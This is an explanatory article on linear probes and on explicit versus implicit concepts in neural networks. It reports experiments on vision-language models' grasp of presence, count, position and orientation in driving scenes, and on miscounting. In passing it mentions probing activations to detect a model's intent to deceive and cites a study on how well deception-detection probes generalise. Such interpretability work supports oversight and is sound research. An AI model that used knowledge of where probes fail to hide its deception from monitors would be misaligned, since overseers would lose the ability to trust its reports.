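# Which concepts training makes explicit in neural networks, and which it leaves implicit

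## What does it mean for a network to hold a concept explicitly or implicitly?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the output is, and an algorithm adjusts the network's millions or billions of weights until the loss is low. Nothing in the finished network labels what it has learned about the world, so researchers have to measure it. The same knowledge can also take quite different forms. A network may hold the number of people in a picture as a quantity that one weighted sum can recover, or only as information about heads and outlines from which the count would still have to be computed. This difference matters to anyone who wants to monitor a model from the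 inside, whether for a pedestrian's heading or for an intention to deceive, because the simplest tools detect only what a weighted sum can recover.

### Activations, directions and the linear probe

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function (such as one that sets negative values to zero) and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Most current models produce one such list for each word or word fragment of a text, or for each small square, or patch, of a picture. A list of numbers is also a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, uses 4,096. A line in this space is a direction for a property of the input if moving the point along it goes with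 a change in that one property, whatever else the input contains. In this field, a concept is any property of the input that can take different values, such as how many people are in a picture.

Researchers usually find directions with a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image classifiers. The researcher runs a trained network on many inputs for which the value of the concept is known, stores the activations h of one layer, and fits a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and softmax is a function that turns scores into probabilities. The researcher trains only W and b and leaves the network unchanged. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, linear probes for the category of the pictured object had an error rate of 99% on the raw input,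 51% after the thirteenth block of layers, and 31% after the sixteenth.

Later layers produce this fall by changing the form of the information about the picture, since they can't add to it. Each layer has only the previous layer's output to work with, and a theorem called the data processing inequality states that processing never increases information. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a page of hexadecimal digits that encode the same lion. The digits contain more information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to escape only from the photograph.

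### Present, explicit and used

Neuroscientists had drawn the same distinction for brains. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (2018), Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that information counts as "explicit" in a brain region when a neuron further along could read it out directly, in the simplest case by taking a weighted sum and applying a threshold. Object categories are not explicit in the retina. Its signals must differ between cats and dogs, or no later stage could tell them apart, but the patterns for cats and dogs are too entangled for a weighted sum to separate.

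A linear decoder's success supports the claim that a region separates cats from dogs only if the decoder is tested on cats and dogs that were not in its training set. A decoder trained to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog will succeed with responses from almost any region, including the retina, because two different images cause two different patterns. Adding photographs does not help if the test reuses them, because a linear decoder has a weight for every response channel and can overfit even a large set.

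A network may not use the information it carries. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, that an internal state can carry information relevant to a system's goals, in an easily readable format, and still play no causal part in behaviour.

These considerations give three tests. A concept is *present* in a set of activations if some decoder recovers it, even if that decoder is complex or specific to one input. It is *explicit* if a linear probe recovers it and still works on new objects, scenes or topics, and *implicit* if it is present but not explicit. A concept is *used* if an intervention shows that it affects the model's output. The intervention may copy activations from one run of the model into another (patching) or add a direction to the activations (steering). In both cases, the output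 should change in the way expected for that concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) treats the path from input to activations separately from the path from activations to output, and calls for every claim to name its model, layer, concept and data. A statement such as "the count is explicit" is shorthand for one that names all four.

### Two patches and two colours

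A picture of a fish could consist of two patches. The network describes each patch by a vector, (1, 0) for a head and (0, 1) for a tail. When the fish faces left, the left patch has (1, 0) and the right patch has (0, 1). Swapping the patches makes the fish face right.

Real pictures have hundreds of patches, and researchers often average their vectors into one, a step called pooling. Here the average is (0.5, 0.5) for both fish, so the pooled vector contains no information about which way the fish faces, and no decoder can recover it. If the patch vectors are instead joined end to end, the left-facing fish becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and the right-facing fish becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). The weights (1, −1, −1, 1) then give them scores of 2 and −2, which a threshold at zero separates.

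The linear probe succeeds on the longer vector only because the researcher lined up the patches, which supplied their arrangement. Facing is implicit in the patches because no single patch encodes it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast between an overall average and separate left and right averages to distinguish explicit from implicit concepts in driving scenes. A later layer could make facing explicit by comparing the two patches and writing the result into both as a third number, 1 for left and −1 for right. The averages would then be (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, −1), so pooling would preserve facing.

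Lining up the patches is not always enough. Let the same vectors stand for the colours of two objects, (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for blue, and let the concept be "same colour". The matching pictures are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and the others are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). A linear readout would have to score both matching pictures above zero and both others below it. But each pair of vectors adds up to (1, 1, 1, 1), so the two pairs have the same total score whatever the weights and offset, and that total cannot be both above and below zero. This is the exclusive-or problem, and one extra layer solves it. One unit adds the two "red" entries and subtracts 1, another does the same for "blue", and both set negative results to zero. The sum of the two units is then 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

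Pooling also affects the two examples differently, removing facing but leaving sameness of colour implicit in the pooled vector. The average colour vector is (1, 0) or (0, 1) when the colours match and (0.5, 0.5) when they differ. Multiplying the two entries distinguishes these cases, but no weighted sum of the entries does.

### Explicitness as a matter of degree

Between one weighted sum and an unlimited computer lie many intermediate decoders. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to whichever family of decoders a reader may employ. Let the cost of a prediction be −log p, where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the correct answer. Usable information is then

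I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the lowest average cost that any decoder in the family achieves without seeing the activations X, and H(Y | X) the lowest it achieves with them. If the family contains every possible function, the result is Shannon's mutual information, the ordinary measure. With four equally frequent colour pictures, the match between the objects amounts to 1 bit for a family that includes the two-unit network above. For linear classifiers it amounts to 0 bits, since their best policy is to answer fifty-fifty every time.

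Xu and colleagues use encryption to show why the family matters. An encrypted message has as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the code can use almost none of it. Decryption creates usable information without violating the data processing inequality, and a layer of a network may do the same.

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, estimate a similar quantity by subtracting a decoder's loss on test data from the uncertainty of the label. They trained small networks to find the dominant colour of a red and green checkerboard and then choose whichever of the left and right targets had that colour. The targets swapped colours at random. After training, the last layer of the smallest network held 1 bit of information about which side to choose and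 about 0 bits about the dominant colour, even though the task cannot be solved without the colour. A network can evidently compute a concept, use it and then discard it, so a finding about one layer may not hold for the next.

The effort needed to decode a concept can also be measured by how much data must be sent. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine sending the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. The sender can transmit a decoder, plus whatever information about the labels the decoder leaves uncertain. Alternatively, the sender can transmit the labels in growing blocks while both parties train the same decoder on the blocks already sent. The first message is shorter when a simple decoder can predict the labels well, and the second is shorter when the decoder learns from few examples.

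They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with two sets of labels, real parts of speech and tags assigned to words at random. In one layer the decoder's accuracy was 97.5% for the real labels and 91.9% for the random ones. That difference looks modest, but the messages differed much more in length. By the first method, the message took 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones, and by the second it took 96 and 515. In the layer below, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real labels (93.7%), but the message for the real labels was still much shorter.

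### What a probe result leaves open

The success on random tags raises the worry that a probe with enough freedom can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised those tags as a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Each word in the vocabulary receives one random tag and keeps it, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It is a good practical reason to prefer linear probes, which scored only 0.1 points lower on parts of speech and memorised far less, though they still memorised some tags. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking, since ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%)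 but its second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that a control task gives each word one fixed tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation, and the task hardly resembles language. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a low score is weak evidence that a property is absent, because it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at one point in the network.

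A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the concept. If most training pictures with a pedestrian also show a pavement, a pavement detector will look like a pedestrian detector until someone tests it on an empty street. For this reason, *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on construction sites, kept both images of each matched pair together when splitting 710 controlled images into training and test sets. The probe then had to recognise the relation between the objects in scenes it had not seen.

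A probe can fail such tests even when the activations contain a general direction. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a search found 8 to 15 dimensions of the activations on which a probe trained on one dataset did nearly as well on a second dataset as a probe trained on that second dataset. Ordinary probe training had missed these dimensions, but the search needed labels from the second dataset, so it can't find them in advance. Ordinary training can miss a general direction partly because a classifier that seeks the widest margin between classes tends to rely on the directions along which activations vary most. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that rescaling the activations, so that all directions vary equally and independently, often makes probes more robust.

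The third gap is between information that a probe can read and information that the model uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes for the birth years of named people in Llama-2-7B. They then took the model's activation for one person, replaced its component along the probe's direction with the value from another person, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed accordingly. An ordinary least-squares probe decoded the year best on the data it was fitted to, with an error of 0.067, but swaps along its direction left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as without any intervention. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, decoded worse (0.251), but swaps along its direction reduced the decade error to 7.1. Swaps along a direction optimised for intervention alone reduced it to 6.4.

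The explanation lies in the weight that regression gives to each principal direction of the activations:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, σ² its variance, λ the penalty and n the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can receive an enormous weight on the strength of a tiny, accidental covariance. New data exposed the bad probe in Llama, where its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. In a toy transformer new data did not expose it. There the least-squares probe predicted unseen cases about ten times better than the ridge probe and still had virtually no effect on the output. Success on new inputs, the condition for calling a concept explicit, is therefore no substitute for an intervention.

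Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its effect in interventions, tested only one large model, and studied regression, whereas most probes are classifiers. The ridge penalty also counteracts whitening, because it suppresses the low-variance directions that whitening amplifies. A probe built to withstand misleading correlations may therefore not be the best one for steering.

Other work finds the same gap in other settings. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe recovered the right answer with 73.9% accuracy, 37 times chance, on trials where the model had picked the wrong answer from a list. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes many features that carry weight in a probe but, when perturbed, change only the probe's output and not the model's behaviour. Conversely, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, could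 flip the answer of a vision model that counts shapes by patching its middle-layer activations, even though probes recovered the count only poorly from those activations.

Interventions establish that a component matters, but not what it does, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) argues. When researchers disable some of a model's attention heads (the units that move information between positions), later components partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the loss of those heads with the compensation.

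### Must concepts be linear at all?

Linear probes make sense only if networks tend to store concepts along directions. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Lee and colleagues distinguish two versions. The strong version, that networks represent all the features they use linearly, has clear counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that networks represent some features linearly, is nearly unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that the hypothesis doesn't cover the feature in a given counterexample.

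A linear probe may also fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues discuss a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified stones as black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes that classified stones on the same board as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. A stone's colour is the exclusive-or of whose stone it is and whose turn it is, and a linear readout cannot recover an exclusive-or from its parts.

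Theory explains part of the linearity. A language model applies only a linear map to its last activations to compute its scores for the next word, so Theodoridis and colleagues argue that anything still non-linear at that stage cannot influence the answer. But experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proposes an explanation based on the constraints of the architecture.

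If decoders can be arbitrarily complex, even a test of whether the network uses a concept becomes too easy to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm. The proof does not guarantee that the map will generalise to new inputs. In experiments, they also found maps that matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out who received a gift in a sentence, and interventions through these maps had the effect the algorithm predicted 100% of the time. As training went on, simpler maps sufficed, but linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

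This last finding is the best argument for the linear standard. A network with random weights may already contain a concept in some form, so training often changes how simply the concept can be read. But the standard does not cleanly separate trained from untrained networks. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that random layers alone cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%, so the untrained network should be one of the baselines.

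### Three training objectives

The loss directly constrains only a network's final layer, and Alain and Bengio regard linear structure in earlier layers as a by-product. Which concepts become explicit should therefore depend on how the loss constrains the final vectors. Three losses dominate the training of models that handle images and text.

Contrastive training uses pairs of images and captions. A vision encoder turns each image into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. For a batch of N pairs, let s(i, j) be the similarity between image i and caption j, and let τ be a constant that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss, known as InfoNCE, is

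L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log ( exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ),

usually averaged with the same expression for captions choosing among images. The fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image i out of all N. The other N − 1 captions are the negatives, and blind guessing costs log N.

Captioning trains a model to write the caption w₁, …, w_T word by word from the image:

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, image).

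There are no negative examples, and every word of the caption contributes to the loss. In most designs, the text decoder can use all the patch vectors instead of a single pooled one.

Next-token prediction drops the image:

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

A token is a word or part of a word. The language model computes a vector for the text so far, takes its inner product with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, and uses a softmax to turn the results into probabilities for the next token. In generative vision-language models, the vision encoder typically comes from contrastive training, sometimes with captioning added, and the language model comes from next-token prediction. Further training then joins the two.

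## Which of presence, count, position and orientation are explicit in vision-language models?

In a generative vision-language model, a small network called the projector converts the vision encoder's patch vectors into the format of the language model's word vectors. When the model gets a simple question about a picture wrong, the fault may lie in the vision encoder, the projector or the language model. To locate such faults, Theodoridis and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of six small models for four concepts: whether an object is present, how many there are, where it is relative to another object, and which way it faces. Theirs seems to be the only study that tests all four under one design, so its results are unusually comparable across concepts.

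### Street scenes that differ in one concept

The pictures come from CARLA, a driving simulator in which a researcher can change one thing about a street and keep the rest the same. Each concept has two tasks. For presence, the road ahead may or may not contain a pedestrian, or a traffic barrel. For count, it contains zero to four pedestrians or zero to four barrels. For position, a truck's left or right blinker is on, or a pedestrian walks on the left or right side of the road. For orientation, a pedestrian or a bicycle moves left or right.

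The object stands 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres from the camera, with 500 images per class at each distance. The task about the side of the road starts at 10 metres because the pedestrian is out of frame at 5. In most tasks, the probes were trained on 400 images per class from eight of the simulator's towns and tested on 50 per class from a town not used in training or validation. A high score therefore meets the requirement that an explicit concept be readable in new scenes. But each probe handled only one distance, so the scores do not show that one direction works at all distances.

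Three of the models, Ovis2.5-2B, InternVL3.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B, are general-purpose. Two are versions of VST-3B, a spatial reasoning model, from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning. The sixth, DriveFusionQA, is fine-tuned for driving. All six have fewer than 4 billion parameters, because the computers that fit in a car cannot run larger models.

### Average pooling and region pooling

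A linear probe needs one vector per image, and storing every patch vector from every layer would have taken too much space. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore averaged the patch vectors in each layer. Averaging loses the patches' arrangement, as with the two-patch fish, so if a probe can still detect a concept from the average, individual patch vectors must encode it in some form. For the position and orientation tasks, they also used region pooling: they split the image into a left and a right part, averaged the patch vectors in each, and joined the two averages into [v_left, v_right]. A concept that a probe can detect only after region pooling counts as implicit.

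Inside the language model, they averaged the vectors at the image positions in the same way and attached the vector of the last token, from which the model computes its answer. That token comes after the question, so a concept may become explicit there only because the question asks about it.

Guessing gives 20% on the five-way count tasks and 50% on the others. To compare them, Theodoridis and colleagues report chance-corrected accuracy,

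a′ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed accuracy and c the accuracy of guessing, and a′ is 0 whenever a is no better than c. An accuracy of 60% on a count task and one of 75% on a left-or-right task both become 50%.

### Results for the four concepts

The table below gives accuracies without the correction, at the shortest distance for each task. Each cell shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the six models. The language-model probes in this table use only the last token.

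| Task | Guessing | Probe, last encoder layer | Probe, last language-model layer | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 50% | 93–100% | 95–100% | 87–100% |
| Barrel present | 50% | 94–99% | 100% | 82–100% |
| Number of pedestrians | 20% | 61–74% | 82–89% | 76–87% |
| Number of barrels | 20% | 74–95% | 96–98% | 74–91% |
| Truck's blinker | 50% | 53–58% | 89–100% | 50–100% |
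| Pedestrian's side of road | 50% | 63–74% | 98–100% | 63–100% |
| Pedestrian's direction | 50% | 56–71% | 61–67% | 45–53% |
| Bicycle's direction | 50% | 70–86% | 75–87% | 38–50% |

Presence is explicit in all six models. Probes do no better than chance in the first layers of the encoder, but by the middle to late layers they are almost perfect for objects 5 to 20 metres away. They remain less accurate at 30 to 50 metres, and the language model closes only part of that gap. For a pedestrian at 50 metres, chance-corrected accuracy in Ovis2.5 rises by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model, perhaps because the language model, unlike the encoder, receives the question.

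Theodoridis and colleagues trace the effect of distance to the encoder, where the gap between near and far objects first appears. Pooling may explain part of this gap. At 30 metres, a pedestrian occupies 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image, or about 0.2% of its area, and a barrel occupies less than 0.1%. Averaging over the whole image therefore dilutes any information in the few patches that cover the object. But the gap persists to the end of the language model, where the probe can also use the last token, which is not averaged, so pooling cannot be the whole explanation.

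Count is also explicit, though less completely. In Ovis2.5 at 10 metres, chance-corrected accuracy rises from 67.6% at layer 12 of the language model to 87.8% at layer 16, and the other models show a similar jump in their middle layers. Barrels are easier to count than pedestrians, probably because they stand side by side while pedestrians overlap.

The encoder's score for count may not show that the encoder computes a count. If each patch vector only records whether the patch shows part of a pedestrian, the average over all patches grows with the area that pedestrians cover. At a fixed distance, that area is roughly proportional to the number of pedestrians, as long as they do not overlap. A probe could then read the count from the average even if the encoder never computed it. The rise in the language model is better evidence that the model itself computes a count, because the last token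 is not an average over patches. However, this result covers only counts from zero to four.

The two position tasks differ in the encoder. For the blinker, average-pooled probes recover almost no position information there. Within one or two middle layers of the language model, chance-corrected accuracy at short distances rises from roughly 10% to 90%, with a slightly smaller increase in DriveFusionQA. The information must already have been in the encoder's output, and region pooling recovers much of it there (about 85% in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL at 5 metres). The language model evidently makes an implicit concept explicit. From 20 metres on, the encoder retains too little of this information, and the increase disappears.

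The pedestrian's side of the road is partly explicit in the encoder, where average-pooled probes reach a chance-corrected accuracy of up to 76% in Ovis2.5. A patch vector that encodes both "pedestrian" and "left half of the picture" would produce this result, since averaging does not separate the two facts. Region pooling makes accuracy nearly perfect at short range. The language model's middle layers again make the concept more explicit, this time at longer distances too.

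Orientation gets no such boost. Average-pooled probes for the pedestrian's direction stay weak throughout every model. Guessing would rarely reach the table's 61–67% on 100 test images, so there is a faint linear trace, but the scores are far below those for the other concepts. With region pooling, probes can partly read the direction at 5 metres in the encoder's middle layers, especially in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but no longer in later layers. The bicycle is larger, and its direction is partly explicit at short range and easy to read after region pooling. At 20 metres or more, chance-corrected accuracy approaches zero with either kind of pooling.

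At the encoder's last layer, orientation (the bicycle's direction, 70–86%) is easier to read than position (the blinker, 53–58%). The language model reverses that order by raising the blinker to 89–100% and leaving the bicycle's direction about the same. Theodoridis and colleagues infer that the language model is the main bottleneck for orientation at short distances. InternVL3.5 is a partial exception, since its projector already loses much of the information about orientation. At least one other study has recovered an object's orientation to within 3 degrees, so some encoders do represent it.

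VST and DriveFusionQA, which had specialised training, show broadly the same patterns as the general-purpose models. The reinforcement learning that distinguishes the two versions of VST barely changed the probe results.

### Do the probes find the concept?

A probe for pedestrians may have learned something particular to pedestrians in CARLA. Theodoridis and colleagues checked this in three ways. They first compared the probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the model has a general direction for presence, the pedestrian and barrel probes should point roughly the same way. Probes for the same concept were more alike than probes for different concepts, although the similarity for presence and position was much lower in InternVL3.5. For orientation, the similarity never exceeded 0.20.

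This check used the last token at the last layer, where the model is about to produce a word. Both presence tasks use the answers "yes" and "no", and both position tasks use "left" and "right", so the shared direction may represent the answer rather than the concept.

Steering gives stronger evidence. Theodoridis and colleagues asked each model to describe a picture briefly while they added a probe's direction to its activations, such as the one from "one pedestrian" to "two pedestrians". They counted a success if the original description mentioned the concept, at least one of five steering strengths changed it as intended, and the rest of the description stayed accurate. Under this fairly generous rule, steering for presence succeeded in 94–100% of valid cases. In all models but DriveFusionQA, steering changed the number of pedestrians in 74–98% of cases and the number of barrels in 43–71%.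 It moved the blinker in 77–100% and the pedestrian to the other side of the road in 88–100%. Steering along the orientation probes did not have the expected effect.

For presence and count, steering only the image positions at the language model's first layer was enough to change a free description. A direction that just encodes "yes" or "two" as the next word is unlikely to explain this effect. The position tasks also required steering in later layers and at the last token, so the position direction may partly represent the word "left" or "right".

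DriveFusionQA was the exception for count. Probes could recover the number of pedestrians well from its activations, but steering changed the number of pedestrians in only 3 of 38 descriptions and the number of barrels in none of 5. The model tended to produce stock phrases about the car driving slowly forward instead. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning for driving weakened the link between the count and the output, though they did not search thoroughly for the best way to steer.

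Theodoridis and colleagues also applied the 5-metre probes, without retraining, to real street photographs from nuScenes, a driving dataset. The presence probes were right on 82–98% of 168 photographs and the count probes on 62–90% of 52, so the directions for these two concepts are not an artefact of simulated images. They could not run a similar test for position with the dataset's labels, and they skipped orientation because its probes had already failed on the simulated scenes.

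### Perceptual and cognitive failure

The last two columns of the table often differ. InternVL3.5 names the correct blinker 50% of the time, which is chance, while a probe on its last token is right 99.9% of the time. Theodoridis and colleagues use this gap to separate two kinds of error. In a perceptual failure, the information is not linearly readable at the model's last layer, so both the probe and the model do badly. In a cognitive failure, the concept is explicit, so the probe succeeds, but the model does not use it properly for that question and gives the wrong answer.

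Most errors about the pedestrian's direction are perceptual failures in this sense. The term "perceptual" can mislead, because the encoder of Ovis2.5 holds the direction implicitly at 5 metres but the language model fails to extract it. Errors about the bicycle's direction are closer to cognitive failures. In the version of VST trained with reinforcement learning, the probe recovers the bicycle's direction with 87% accuracy, but the model answers correctly only 38% of the time. Cognitive failures are also common in counting barrels, and later studies of counting have found the same gap between probe accuracy and model accuracy.

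Training seems able to narrow the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's without changing what is explicit. VST named the correct blinker in 58% of images before reinforcement learning and 81% after, while the probe's accuracy went from 98% to almost 100%.

Some cognitive failures may be due to wording. The models had to answer with a single word from a list, and the token with the highest probability counted as the answer. But a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens contains many near-synonyms, such as "none" for "no" or the fragment "tw" for "two", which can take probability away from the expected word. Theodoridis and colleagues trained a classifier on the output scores, limiting it to a handful of tokens. In many tasks it selected such near-synonyms and closed most of the gap. In others, including the bicycle's direction in the earlier version of VST, it found no useful tokens.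 The form of the question also matters. When the researchers asked about the blinker without listing the options and compared the probabilities of the two answers, Ovis2.5's score fell from 100% to 50%.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, had found a similar gap for counting in older models. In InstructBLIP and three LLaVA models, probes on the encoder recovered the number of objects (one to four) with 93–97% accuracy, while the models answered correctly 74–82% of the time. For spatial relations such as "above" and "left of", they found the opposite, with weak probes on the encoder and better results at the language model's output, and concluded that these models need better encoders. But their probes used average-pooled vectors. The blinker task produces the same pattern even though region pooling showed that the encoder had kept the information, so weak average-pooled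 probes are poor evidence that an encoder has lost it.

### Limits of the driving-scene study

Theodoridis and colleagues used only two tasks per concept, and the two for orientation gave noticeably different results. The simulated images have simpler textures and less varied objects than real streets, and only the findings on presence and count have any support from photographs. The study used linear probes alone, so a concept that the probes missed may still be present. Region pooling reduces each image to two averages and discards most of the arrangement within each half, so a low score after pooling is limited evidence that a concept is absent.

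The study cannot show which training objective produced which result, because its encoders were trained on mixtures of objectives. For example, SigLIP 2, the encoder family in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, was trained with contrastive matching, captioning and self-supervised losses. All six models were then trained further to join the encoder and language model. Attributing the weakness in orientation to contrastive training would require comparing encoders that differ only in their training objective.

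### Frontier models

Much larger models still make errors about count and position, though rarely on any single easy question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four related prompts. The five best models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted as solved only if the model answered all four prompts correctly on every repeated attempt.

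Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. Images appear in 58% of the prompts (316 of 544), so visual errors are more frequent than the mix of prompts alone would suggest. The main types were misjudged position, direction or path (31%) and miscounted objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. These are broadly the concepts that were least explicit in the small models' encoders.

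Models score much lower on a harder selection of questions. For *HumanSightBench* (2026), Su, Lin and colleagues collected 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly without help, then removed those that models had already mastered. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the rest within three tries, but only 27.5% of the counting questions. Kelly and colleagues also built their exam from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Neither set of scores measures how often models err on ordinary pictures, and the large difference between them comes at least partly from how each team chose its questions. Both teams scored answers without examining activations, so their results don't show whether a frontier model that miscounts lacks an explicit count or has one and fails to use it.

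## Why do models miscount when the count is in their activations?

In the driving scenes, several models gave the wrong number of barrels even though a probe could read the right number from the last layer. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. Four studies from 2026 examine such failures more closely by comparing what a probe reads with what the model answers.

### How well current models count

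In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, running at low reasoning effort, to count black dots and objects in photographs and reply with a single number. The table shows six of the models. Its second column gives the largest number of dots up to which smoothed accuracy stayed at 80% or more.

| Model | Reliable up to | 1–60 dots | Photographs, 2–10 objects | Photographs, 8–80 objects |
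|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 dots | 100% | 89% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 dots | 96% | 92% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 dots | 72% | 74% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 dots | 48% | 66% | 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 dots | 48% | 67% | 12% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 dots | 54% | 59% | 14% |

Some of these limits are uncertain (the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 6 to 50), but the differences between models are large. Every model mostly undercounts beyond its limit. Even the two Gemini models are right on only about 20% of photographs with 61 to 80 objects.

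Models score far lower on puzzles that require a careful search of the whole picture. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes many counting tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 puzzles (10.6%) and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. None of the six models tested counted the loops in a tangle correctly in any of five attempts.

### Numbers that a model never learned to attach to pictures

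Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small vision-language model from scratch, so they knew which numbers its training data included. The model learned to count characters in text up to 99 and black stones in pictures of Go boards up to 49. It counted both perfectly within these ranges. With 50 or more black stones, its accuracy fell to 0%, although it could answer "75" when counting characters in text.

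Each stone fills exactly one patch. Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe f to decide from a single patch vector zᵢ whether the patch shows a black stone, using only boards with at most 49 stones, and then added up its decisions:

N = Σᵢ f(zᵢ).

The sum of the probe's outputs across patches almost always equalled the true number, even on boards with 120 stones. Pang and colleagues conclude that the quantity is linearly readable. But the probe only detects stones, and the researchers add up its outputs. Their result shows that each patch vector explicitly encodes whether a black stone is there, but not that the model explicitly encodes the count.

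Two further experiments give more direct evidence about the count. When Pang and colleagues hid up to four stones from the model's attention, its answer almost always dropped by exactly that number, so the model does use these patch vectors. They also trained it, again on boards with at most 49 stones, to judge whether a board has as many stones as a text has characters. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, although it could not name any of these numbers. A rough estimate of quantity might be enough for that score.

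The wrong answers cluster at 49, 5 and 6, or are empty. Pang and colleagues regard them as memorised defaults, but some may have a simpler explanation. The model writes numbers digit by digit, and during its training on pictures an answer that began with 5 or 6 always ended after that digit. When it answers "5" for 57 stones, it could be writing the correct first digit and then stopping because it learned to stop there.

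Pang and colleagues propose that the model represents number separately for pictures and for text, with no general link between the two. In 74% of cases, the attention heads needed for one task did not overlap with those needed for the other. This is weak evidence, since the decoder has only four heads. Qwen3-VL-32B, a large pretrained model, also miscounts when a probe can recover the count from its activations. On boards with up to 20 stones, the model's accuracy dropped after five stones and approached zero by 15, while the summed probe was off by less than 0.1 stones on average.

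### Two readings of the same vector

The count could still get lost between the patch vectors and the output, so *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) probes the vector from which the model computes the first token of its answer. The dataset contains 32,233 clips from exercise videos and 10,000 simple animations, such as a flashing disc, each with an action that repeats 1 to 20 times. The probe is a linear classifier with one class per count, trained on 1,000 labelled clips and tested on exercise videos not used in training. The table gives the average error in repetitions.

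| Model and clips | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, exercise | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, exercise, 14–20 repetitions | 6.35 | 2.75 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, animations | 7.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, exercise | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, exercise, 14–20 repetitions | 13.43 | 3.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, animations | 7.77 | 0.59 |

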